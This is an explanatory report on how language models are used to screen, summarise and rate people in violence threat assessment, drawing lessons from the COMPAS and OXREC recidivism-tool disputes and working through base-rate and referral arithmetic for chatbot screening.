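# Language models as assistants to human threat assessors, and how to oversee them

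## What threat assessors do and where language models enter the work

Threat assessment means gathering and weighing information about a particular person to judge whether that person may commit violence and what would prevent it. Police officers, psychologists, school staff, social workers and probation officers do this work, and recently reviewers at AI companies have started doing it too. The assessor is the person who makes or signs the judgment. A case often starts with something small, such as a message that frightened someone, a remark that a pupil repeated to a teacher, or a prisoner's approaching release date. The assessor collects what others know about the person, forms a view and chooses a response, which may be a conversation, treatment, closer supervision, a referral to police or no action.

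Police also forecast crime across whole populations, which is a different task from threat assessment. Toni Rogers, in *How Law Enforcement Is Using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an article for a police trade magazine, describes software that uses past data to forecast crime trends and identify high-risk areas. A forecast that burglaries are likely to rise in one district can help police decide where to patrol without being right about any particular person. A threat assessment is about a named person, who may lose a job, a school place or their liberty because of it, or may get help that nobody had offered before.

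### Three ways of judging risk

An assessor can read the file, talk to the person and decide from experience. This unaided judgment adapts to any case, but two assessors may focus on different facts, and neither has to show which facts led to their conclusion.

An actuarial tool removes most of that freedom. It uses a fixed formula to turn recorded facts, such as age and number of convictions, into a risk score. Its designers usually derive the formula from the records of people whose later conduct they know. Anyone who enters the same facts gets the same score. But the formula does not account for facts its designers left out, so a man who bought a rifle yesterday may get the same score as he did last week.

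Structured professional judgment is a compromise between unaided judgment and formula-based scoring. The assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, which helps prevent important omissions, and then weighs them to reach an overall judgment without a formula. Researchers have tried language models on two instruments that work this way, the TRAP-18 and the HCR-20.

### The TRAP-18 and the HCR-20

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is for people who may carry out an ideologically motivated attack alone. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed it and earns income from it. Its 18 items call for coding: the assessor marks each one as present, absent or unknown. Eight of them are warning behaviours, patterns of conduct that tend to appear close in time to an attack. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into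 Forensic Risk Assessment*, a paper that Meloy co-wrote, define them along these lines:

- Pathway: researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack. Grievances and first thoughts of violence do not count.
- Fixation: a growing, pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, while work or social life deteriorates.
- Identification: a wish to be a warrior, an attachment to weapons or military gear, admiration for earlier attackers, or a view of oneself as the agent of a cause.
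- Novel aggression: a first act of violence, apparently unrelated to the planned attack, by which the person tests whether they are capable of it.
- Energy burst: more frequent or more varied activity connected with the target, even if each act looks innocent.
- Leakage: telling a third party, which may be an online audience, of an intent to harm the target.
- Last resort: signs that the person sees no choice left but violence, and sees a need to act now.
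- Directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or to the police before the act.

The other ten items are background characteristics, more distant from any attack. They are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage; an ideology that justifies acting; a failed attempt to join an extremist or other group; dependence on an online community; thwarted ambitions in work or study; increasingly strident and absolute thinking and emotion; failure to form lasting sexual relationships; mental disorder; creativity and innovation in tactics; and a history of criminal violence.

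Marking one warning behaviour as present is enough to put a case under active management, whereas background characteristics alone call for monitoring. For the most reliable result, Acklin and colleagues recommend using an interview with the person, interviews with people who know them, and public records. The instrument helps a team decide whom to attend to first, but Acklin and colleagues state that it does not predict who will commit terrorism.

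The HCR-20 covers violence more generally. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* describes it as a set of guidelines for adults in prisons, forensic services and psychiatric care, in institutions or in the community. Ten of its twenty factors are historical, such as earlier violence and substance use. Five are clinical and concern the person's recent state, including insight and violent thoughts. The last five are risk-management factors and concern the person's future circumstances, such as housing, personal support and stress.

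In the current version, the assessor rates each factor and also judges how relevant it is to the person being assessed (Gunenc et al., 2025). The assessor then writes a formulation (an explanation of why this person might become violent), sketches scenarios of what could happen, and plans how to manage the risk. Simon Fraser University, where the instrument was partly written, calls it the most commonly used of its kind in the world. The university counts more than 200 evaluations of the instrument, but these concern Version 2.

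### What a language model is, and its four roles

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the model builds its reply piece by piece from those estimates. Smith, Shute and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System*, warn that these models can produce entirely fabricated statements. Most people call these hallucinations, but "invented detail" is a plainer name for a statement that no source supports. An invented detail can read as smoothly as a true one because the model can write fluently whether or not the file contains the fact.

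In threat assessment, a language model can screen messages, summarise files, code risk factors and propose a rating. Organisations already use models to screen and summarise, though some of the summarising is in neighbouring fields. The evidence on coding and rating comes from trials.

Screening means sorting through a stream of messages or tips and flagging those that a person should read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations. The systems include classifiers, which sort items into categories, and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and a small share of the conversations get a deeper investigation that rates the level of risk against structured criteria. If a conversation indicates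 an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has made at least one. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

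Schools buy screening from outside companies. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Ten reported automated flagging by AI, but only six reported a second review by people. Twelve also monitor pupils outside school, around the clock, and two have their own staff respond to crises and contact the police at their discretion. The count of ten includes any kind of AI, so some of these products may use software older than language models.

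Summarising condenses a long record into something an assessor can read quickly. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that thinks the tool could be unlawful, dates its full rollout to April 2026 and identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Asylum officials judge claims to protection rather than risks of violence, but like threat assessors they must read one person's account and take responsibility for a decision. The minister Alex Norris wrote in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must still read all the evidence. Policing is closer to threat assessment, and Rogers writes that the Richland County Sheriff's Department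 in South Carolina uses AI to analyse all of its body-camera footage within minutes of upload.

To code a case with a language model, the assessor gives the model the case material and the instrument's definitions, and the model marks each factor and cites the evidence for each mark. Acklin and colleagues tried this on one anonymised case, using ChatGPT-4o and the TRAP-18.

A model can go further and propose a rating of how dangerous the person is overall. In the pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, experts and language models assessed the same synthetic cases with the HCR-20, and the models gave consistently higher overall risk scores. Clinical research is also at an early stage. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) tested models on suicide, partner violence and substance misuse, and called for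 rigorous validation before anyone considers using them with real patients.

### Counting the errors among 1,000 people

A few terms recur in debates about such tools, and an invented example makes them easier to understand. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 would commit violence if nobody intervened. A screening test flags 8 of those 10, but it also flags one in ten of the other 990.

| | Would commit violence | Would not | Total |
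|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group who would go on to commit violence, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the test flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, 891 of 990, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it does flag, 99 of 990, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Here it is 8 of 107, or about 7.5%, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms despite the seemingly high sensitivity and specificity.

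The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If the same test is used on a group that earlier checks have narrowed until one person in five is dangerous, 160 of 240 flags are correct, or 67%. If one person in a thousand is dangerous, fewer than 1% of flags are correct. A tool that is useful in a secure hospital could therefore be close to useless on the open message traffic of a chatbot. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The test in the table classifies 899 of the 1,000 people correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify 990 correctly and miss all ten dangerous people.

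The common remedy for false alarms is to have a person read every flagged case, but this helps only to the extent that the person judges the case independently of the flag. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, when one's own check would have done better. A reviewer with this bias would judge some of the 99 harmless people dangerous because the software had flagged them. Even a perfectly independent reviewer will not find the two dangerous people the test missed if nobody opens the 893 unflagged cases.

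### Why agencies want help, and why it is hard to oversee

One reason to use language models in threat assessment is the volume of messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with searching millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing content. Without software to select messages, the team would have to read at random or wait for complaints.

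Saving time is another reason to use language models. The two trained people in the TRAP-18 trial needed 3 hours and 2.5 hours to code the case, and ChatGPT-4o needed less than 2 minutes. That comparison overstates the saving, since somebody first had to write the model a guide to the instrument, and somebody has to check its output. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) also gives staff time as the reason for the ministry's tools. *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*, from the immigration news service EIN, puts the average saving from summaries at 23 minutes a case, because officials can review the transcripts faster. It is unclear how much of that saving would remain if officials read all the evidence, as the minister requires. For criminal justice as a whole, Smith and colleagues found little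 empirical evidence for or against the promised benefits of such products.

Assessors also disagree. The two coders in the TRAP-18 trial agreed on all eight warning behaviours but disagreed on two of the ten background characteristics. The man in the file had sent emails to various targets and posted on social media. One coder counted this as dependence on an online community, but the other did not, because the messages went only one way. Only one coder took his four marriages as a failure to form lasting relationships. Acklin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement varied widely. On scales where 1 means perfect agreement, one study of the TRAP-18 reported an average of about 0.9, and a later one reported values between 0.20 and 0.63. Software that applied one reading of each definition every time would remove some of this disagreement, though it could be consistently wrong.

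Violence is too rare for an agency to check such help by counting outcomes, as a bank can check a fraud filter by counting a month's losses. At the 1% base rate in the table, a team that handles 100 cases a year would expect one act of violence a year, and would need decades to tell a tool that catches 80% of dangerous people from one that catches 60%. *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis* (2026), a paper on forensic psychiatry, adds that accuracy alone cannot settle whether a model is fit for use, because some errors do more harm than others. Missing a future killer, for example, does not do the same harm as detaining a harmless patient.

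Violence may also come months or years after an assessment. By then the vendor may have replaced the model twice, so any lesson from the case would apply to a model no longer in use.

The hardest problem is that assessors change the outcome they are trying to predict. When police visit someone and no attack follows, the record doesn't show whether they prevented one or alarmed a harmless person. Nobody will learn what the woman in Florida would have done if Anthropic had not reported her. The same problem makes OpenAI's 200 referrals hard to interpret, and, as Rijo points out, the company also gave no baseline to compare them with.

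Researchers therefore often compare models' judgments with experts' judgments instead of with what later happened. Acklin and colleagues used one senior forensic psychologist's marks as their gold standard and left the prediction of actual violence to later research. A model that agreed with that psychologist on every item would also repeat any mistakes the psychologist made.

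## What the disputes over recidivism scores teach anyone choosing a tool

An agency considering a language model for threat assessment has little direct evidence to go on, but it can learn from older software. Courts, prisons and probation services have long used actuarial tools to estimate the risk of recidivism, or reoffending. Recidivism is much more common than the attacks that threat assessors try to prevent, so researchers have been able to compare thousands of scores with what happened later. The best-documented dispute is about an American tool called COMPAS. A Dutch inspection from 2026 found a different kind of failure, in which an agency had programmed a published formula incorrectly.

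### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from the 1990s and belongs to Equivant, formerly Northpointe. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on risk instruments, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

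In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica tested these scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and then searched for each person's later criminal record. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism and treated any score above "low" as a flag. For 7,214 people they had a full two years of records. These are the results for Black and white defendants, with base rates worked out from the counts:

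| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool was nearly twice as likely to have flagged Black defendants as white defendants. It was also much more likely to have given low scores to white defendants who were arrested again than to Black defendants who were. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

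Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing in both groups. It pointed to the positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who were arrested again, which was similar for Black (63%) and white (59%) defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls equality on this measure predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, a related standard that requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met both standards for race, with predictive parity holding at the cut-offs that matter in practice.

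A "high" score indicated a greater risk for men than for women. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with that score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A buyer can therefore introduce an error that the developer already had a way to reduce.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were answering different questions. ProPublica asked how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, which is what matters to someone wrongly flagged. Northpointe asked how many of the flagged people reoffended, which is what matters to an official reading a score. Chouldechova showed that an imperfect tool generally cannot give groups equal results on both measures when their base rates differ.

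The proof needs only counting. Take 1,000 people and call the base rate p, so that 1,000 × p of them reoffend. Call the share of reoffenders that the tool misses FNR, for false-negative rate. The tool then correctly flags 1,000 × p × (1 − FNR) people. If the positive predictive value, PPV, is 0.6, three flags in five are correct, so there are two false flags for every three correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate, FPR:

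FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and misses 35% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending, which are 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
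| False-positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet a harmless person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The first group has more reoffenders, so the tool makes more correct flags there and, because flags are equally reliable in both groups, more false ones too. Those false flags are also spread over fewer harmless people.

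The Broward figures fit the formula, which gives a false-positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Part of that gap arises because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders. If it had missed 28% of them, as it did of Black reoffenders, and the other white figures had stayed the same, the white false-positive rate would have been about 32%, still well below 45%.

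An agency can equalise the false-positive rates if it accepts that a flag will be right more often in one group than in the other. In the invented example, raising the second group's false-positive rate to 43% while still missing 35% of its reoffenders would produce 303 false flags and 195 correct ones. A flag would then be right 39% of the time in that group and 60% of the time in the other. Only a perfect tool or equal base rates would remove the conflict.

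Which error matters more depends on what follows a flag. Chouldechova's argument about harm concerns settings where a high score brings a harsher penalty, such as higher bail or a longer sentence. She notes that some agencies use scores to decide who gets help, in which case a flag may be a benefit. Threat assessment teams do both, sometimes with the same person, so a team needs to settle what it will do with a flag before it can decide which error rates are acceptable. Someone also has to choose the cut-off. Some critics thought ProPublica had set it too low, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at a higher cut-off as well. She cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. With a range that wide, an agency could justify many different cut-offs and present any of them as neutral.

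The formula does not explain everything ProPublica alleged. The reporters also compared Black and white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record, and found the Black defendants 45% more likely to get a score above "low". Other facts in the COMPAS calculation might explain some of this difference. Northpointe told ProPublica that these included education and employment, but would not reveal the exact calculation, which it considered proprietary. Outsiders could therefore count the tool's errors but not trace them to particular facts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court nevertheless allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores.

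### Do formulas judge better than people?

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) casts doubt on the argument that COMPAS might be worth using despite its uneven errors because people make worse ones. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, with facts such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

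Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* reports that individuals predicting recidivism were right 63% of the time on average, and 67% when their answers were pooled. The COMPAS algorithm was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid then built a formula that reached 67% using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Farid said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that the explanation was fairly obvious, since young people with many convictions are high-risk.

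Dressel and Farid contrasted their two facts with the 137 features of COMPAS. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. That weakens the contrast, but the two facts still predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. An agency that buys a complicated tool should therefore want to see it predict better than a simple one on the same cases.

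The comparison with people is less secure. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), argued that the experiment made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only facts that help predict crime, whereas an official has to find those facts in a file full of other material. Participants also learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. Several of these critics worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed its own risk tool, and had spent much of their careers on such tools. But another team tested their objections.

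Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases. Two sets came from Broward County. The other two included details such as employment and substance use, and came from agencies that used a different instrument, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Lin and colleagues told only some participants, after each case, whether they had been right. In the LSI-R sets, they also varied how much information participants saw.

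A replication under the original conditions produced nearly the original result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. The gap was wider when the outcome was rarer. In a set where only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Without feedback, people kept overestimating the risk, even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the base rate.

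Since a program that flagged nobody would also have been right about 89% of the time, Lin and colleagues checked how well people and tools ranked defendants from most to least risky. In one LSI-R set, 9% of the people on probation had gone back to prison or jail. Participants who saw the fuller descriptions and got no feedback placed 58% of these people in the riskier half of the group, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R placed 74% there, and a formula that Lin and colleagues fitted to the same data placed 80%. People did no worse with the extra details but made little use of them, while the fitted formula ranked defendants better when it had them.

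Threat assessors deal with rare violence, long files and little feedback, which are much the same conditions faced by the participants who did worst. But the participants were members of the public on a paid website, so the result cannot show how trained assessors would have done. Researchers from the earlier study also contested the findings, as Scientific American reported in 2020.

Older research on professionals supports the same conclusion. Holsinger and colleagues trace the comparison of formulas with expert judgment back to the 1920s. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and others, which pooled 41 studies and found that statistical methods predicted a range of outcomes better than clinicians did, with a clear advantage for violence and other crime. A formula is at least consistent, whereas a clinician may weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next and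 seldom finds out which judgment was right.

This is the main argument for using tools, and it is strongest when the alternative is unaided judgment. Lin and colleagues also report that people predict violence better when they work from a structured list of risk factors, as users of the HCR-20 do. A new tool should therefore have to outperform a trained assessor using such a list, which is much harder than outperforming one who has only a case file and intuition.

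The formulas are only moderately accurate. ProPublica found that when one defendant in a pair reoffended and the other did not, COMPAS gave the reoffender the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Northpointe's own study put the figure at 68%, below the 70% it treated as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. Only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged for violent crime were later charged with one. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, which found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the people who had developed them.

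### A new arrest is not the same as a new crime

Researchers want to know who committed another crime, but all of these figures rely on records of arrests, charges or returns to prison. The figures therefore count people whom police arrest by mistake as reoffenders and miss people who reoffend without getting caught. Jail and supervision also affect who has the chance to offend and who gets caught.

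This would matter less if police caught the same share of offenders everywhere. Suppose that 40% of released people reoffend in each of two districts, but police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one and 30% in the other. The recorded rates will be 24% and 12%. A formula fitted to those records will estimate that living in the first district doubles a person's risk. If its developers test it against new arrests from the same districts, it will appear well calibrated. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

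The base rates in the COMPAS dispute, 51% and 39%, are rates of new arrests, and nobody knows the corresponding rates of new crimes. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* reports Dressel's view that leaving race out of a formula does not solve the problem, because Black Americans are more likely to have earlier convictions on record, and that difference still affects the score. Chouldechova's arithmetic holds for any outcome measure, but it cannot show how much of the gap in base rates comes from conduct and how much from policing.

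Researchers who want to measure the distortion face the same gap in the records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 study, used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. The data included later arrests, but the researchers had to simulate later offences because no record of them exists.

The kind of crime matters as well. A "recidivist" in the main COMPAS analysis may have been arrested for a minor offence. In the sample that Lin and colleagues used, police arrested 48% of defendants again for any crime but only 11% for a violent one. A tool can be useful for predicting arrests in general and still be little help in predicting who will hurt someone. Developers of threat assessment tools are strongly tempted to use police visits, school suspensions or experts' ratings in place of attacks, because data on them are much easier to collect. A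 buyer should find out exactly which event the tool was tested against, and who decided whether to record it.

### What went wrong with OXREC

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, found that the Dutch probation service had never correctly used the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OXREC), which it adopted in 2018. OXREC had looked safer than COMPAS. It came from a university, its formula was public, and the service had asked the developers to test it on Dutch data before adopting it.

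OXREC takes facts such as age, sex, work, income and drug misuse, gives each a weight, and converts the total into the chance of reoffending within one or two years. It has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The service's programmers had swapped the two formulas, so the software overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for those who had. They had also typed the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the risk for drug users look too low.

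Other problems came from moving the tool to a new country. Its weights came from 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service used it on people who had never been to prison and on suspects awaiting trial. Eleven of the thirteen facts were defined differently in the Dutch version. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. In the Dutch test, the chance that the tool ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender fell from 75% to 68%. It also predicted too much reoffending, so the developers lowered everyone's predicted risk by a constant factor but kept the Swedish weights.

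The service left out two factors from the original formula, and both omissions caused errors. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which the Dutch test data did not record. The software treated everyone as free of it, so people who had such an illness got scores that were too low. The other was migration background, which the service removed to avoid discrimination. Since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background, the software gave every Dutch person 30.75% of the weight for it. The inspectorate explains that such averaging can work for estimates about a population but produces errors for individuals. The sound method would have been to refit all the weights without the missing factors.

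Inspectors calculated the risk for all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, once with the intended formula and once with the service's version. The service's version put 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending, about 14% too low and 7% too high. For violent reoffending, where the two formulas differ less, 6% were in the wrong category. The share of actual cases in the wrong category could be higher or lower, because the calculation counts every combination once and some are far more common among real people than others. The inspectorate nevertheless presents the 21% as an estimate for actual cases. It did not investigate how the wrong scores had affected the service's advice to courts.

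The service used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Its staff had to enter their own judgment after seeing the score, but this did not expose the fault. An officer who sees a risk of 34% where the correct figure is 39% has no reason to be suspicious, and the software did not show the weights behind the number. Anyone who compared the published formula with the program code could easily have found the fault, but nobody did so for seven years.

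The service also failed to act on a warning about discrimination. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck wrote that OXREC's score for a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and took no steps to measure the effect. The inspectorate considers both the neighbourhood score and income likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and judged their use unlawful without safeguards that the service had not put in place. By the service's own account, the neighbourhood score changed results by only 0 to 2% on average, so the service took a legal risk for an input that contributed little. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government says that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions and that the service is now studying the matter.

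The labels also caused confusion. In OXREC, "high" means a risk of at least 50% for general reoffending and at least 30% for violent reoffending. The service also uses the STATIC-99R, a tool for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, where "high" starts at 19.6%. The software gave staff a percentage for OXREC but only the label for the STATIC-99R, so an officer could easily assume that "high" meant the same in both.

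The service has since paused OXREC. The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) wants it back in use once the improvements are complete, because it believes that responsible use makes advice more efficient and consistent. That position is reasonable, since the older evidence still favours formulas over unaided judgment and most of OXREC's faults can be repaired.

### Which lessons carry over to language models

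The arithmetic of error rates applies to any tool that flags some people and not others, including a language model. If groups differ in their base rates, a vendor cannot promise both equally reliable flags and equal error rates unless the model makes no mistakes. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off, but a buyer can calculate all the disputed rates from the four counts in the first table if the vendor gives them separately for each group. Because violence is rare, those counts may be too small to support firm conclusions, in which case the vendor should admit that fairness between groups is unknown.

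Language models should also be compared with a simple alternative. Dressel and Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy using only two facts about each defendant, so a model that reads a whole file won't necessarily do better than a short checklist. The OXREC case shows that an agency also needs to test a tool locally, with its own definitions and the software its staff will use. A good result from another country or from the developer's laboratory would not have revealed the swapped formulas.

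The evidence that formulas beat clinicians is much harder to apply to language models. Those formulas used weights fitted to known outcomes and applied them the same way to every case. A general-purpose language model that reads a file and calls someone "high risk" does neither. Its developers trained it mainly to produce text, and its rating may depend more on how people write about dangerous men than on any record of what such men later did. It may still rate cases well, but the research on actuarial tools is no substitute for testing the model itself.

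A language model's ratings are also harder to check. Inspectors could prove that OXREC was wrong because a published formula fixed the correct answer for every combination of thirteen facts. No published formula fixes the correct rating for each file a language model might read, or shows how much weight the model gives to a threat, a divorce or a rifle. That weight can change if someone rewords the instruction or puts the same facts in a different order. It can also change when the vendor replaces the model, even if the agency has altered nothing. Any explanation the model writes for its rating is also generated text, and may not describe how the model reached that rating.

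An agency can still learn a good deal about a model without seeing its inner workings, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. It can keep a fixed set of cases, change one detail at a time and see whether the rating changes. If it can download the model's weights, it can also keep the same version for years. These checks can show that a model treats similar people differently, but they cannot cover every possible file the way the Dutch inspectors covered every combination of answers.

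Limiting what the model decides can keep part of the process open to inspection. The model could mark the risk factors, and a written rule could combine them. The TRAP-18 already has such a rule, under which one warning behaviour is enough to put a case under active management. Anyone can check whether a team followed that rule, but someone has to go back to the file to check whether the model was right to mark the behaviour as present.

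## Screening messages and tips, and deciding which to pass to police

AI companies, schools and police tip lines receive far more text than their staff could read, so they use software to pick out messages for people to review. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later. Assessors never see the cases of dangerous users whom the software misses. When a reviewer reports a harmless user to the police, the next person to judge the case may be an officer sent to that user's home.

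### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI and Anthropic both use software to flag conversations, which an employee then reads. At OpenAI, the software ranges from simple blocklists to reasoning models that read the text. Reviewers look at the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, move it down the queue, ban the user or send the case for closer investigation. Users can appeal against a ban.

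People have to read the flagged conversations because very different users can write similar things. A novelist, a frightened pupil and a future attacker might all ask how a school shooting unfolded. A message that seems harmless by itself can also be worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations, so reviewers need the history as well as the flagged sentence.

Banning a user and reporting one to the police are separate decisions. A ban depends on whether the user broke the company's rules, which the company can usually tell from the messages alone. To decide whether to report someone, it has to judge what they might do offline, and the messages may reveal little about that. The company also cannot take back a report, whereas it can reverse a mistaken ban. But a ban carries a risk too, because the user may carry on somewhere the company cannot see.

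### A million users, ten of them dangerous

Violent intent is so rare among chatbot users that even a very good screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom intend to commit violence. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag 9 of those 10 and about 1,000 of the harmless users, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

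Reviewers now read all 1,009 flagged accounts. If they recognise 80% of the dangerous users and clear 99% of the harmless ones, they pass about 7 dangerous people and 10 harmless people to the police. Roughly four referrals in ten are correct, which is much better than the software alone. At ten minutes an account, one person would need about four working weeks to read them all.

This result depends on the reviewers judging each case for themselves. If the flag sways them, they may clear only 90% of the harmless people instead of 99%. The share of harmless people they refer then rises from 1% to 10%, or from about 10 people to about 100, and only 7% of referrals are correct. Reviewers who trust the flag might also catch more of the dangerous users, but even if they referred all 9, only about 8% of their referrals would be correct.

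| | Dangerous people | Harmless people | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred by independent reviewers | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |
| Referred by reviewers swayed by the flag | 7.2 | 100 | 7% |
| Referred by independent reviewers after a looser screen | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The last row shows what happens if the company loosens the software until it flags all 10 dangerous users, which lowers its specificity to 99%. The reviewers must now read about 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000. If they are as accurate as before, they refer 8 dangerous people instead of 7.2, and 100 harmless people instead of 10. Each additional dangerous person comes with about 110 additional harmless ones. Anyone proposing a lower threshold should look at this ratio rather than the average across all referrals, which is only 12.5 harmless people for each dangerous one.

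Real reviewers may find it difficult to clear 99% of the harmless people. The software chose those 1,000 people because their messages looked like those of someone dangerous, so they are much harder to clear than ordinary users. A company that tested its reviewers on a random sample of conversations would overestimate how accurately they clear the people the software flags.

The company also can't easily find out how many dangerous users it has missed. It can count the cases its reviewers dismiss, but it learns that the software failed to flag a dangerous user only if that user attacks somebody, and perhaps not even then.

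### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) counts 27 wounded. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

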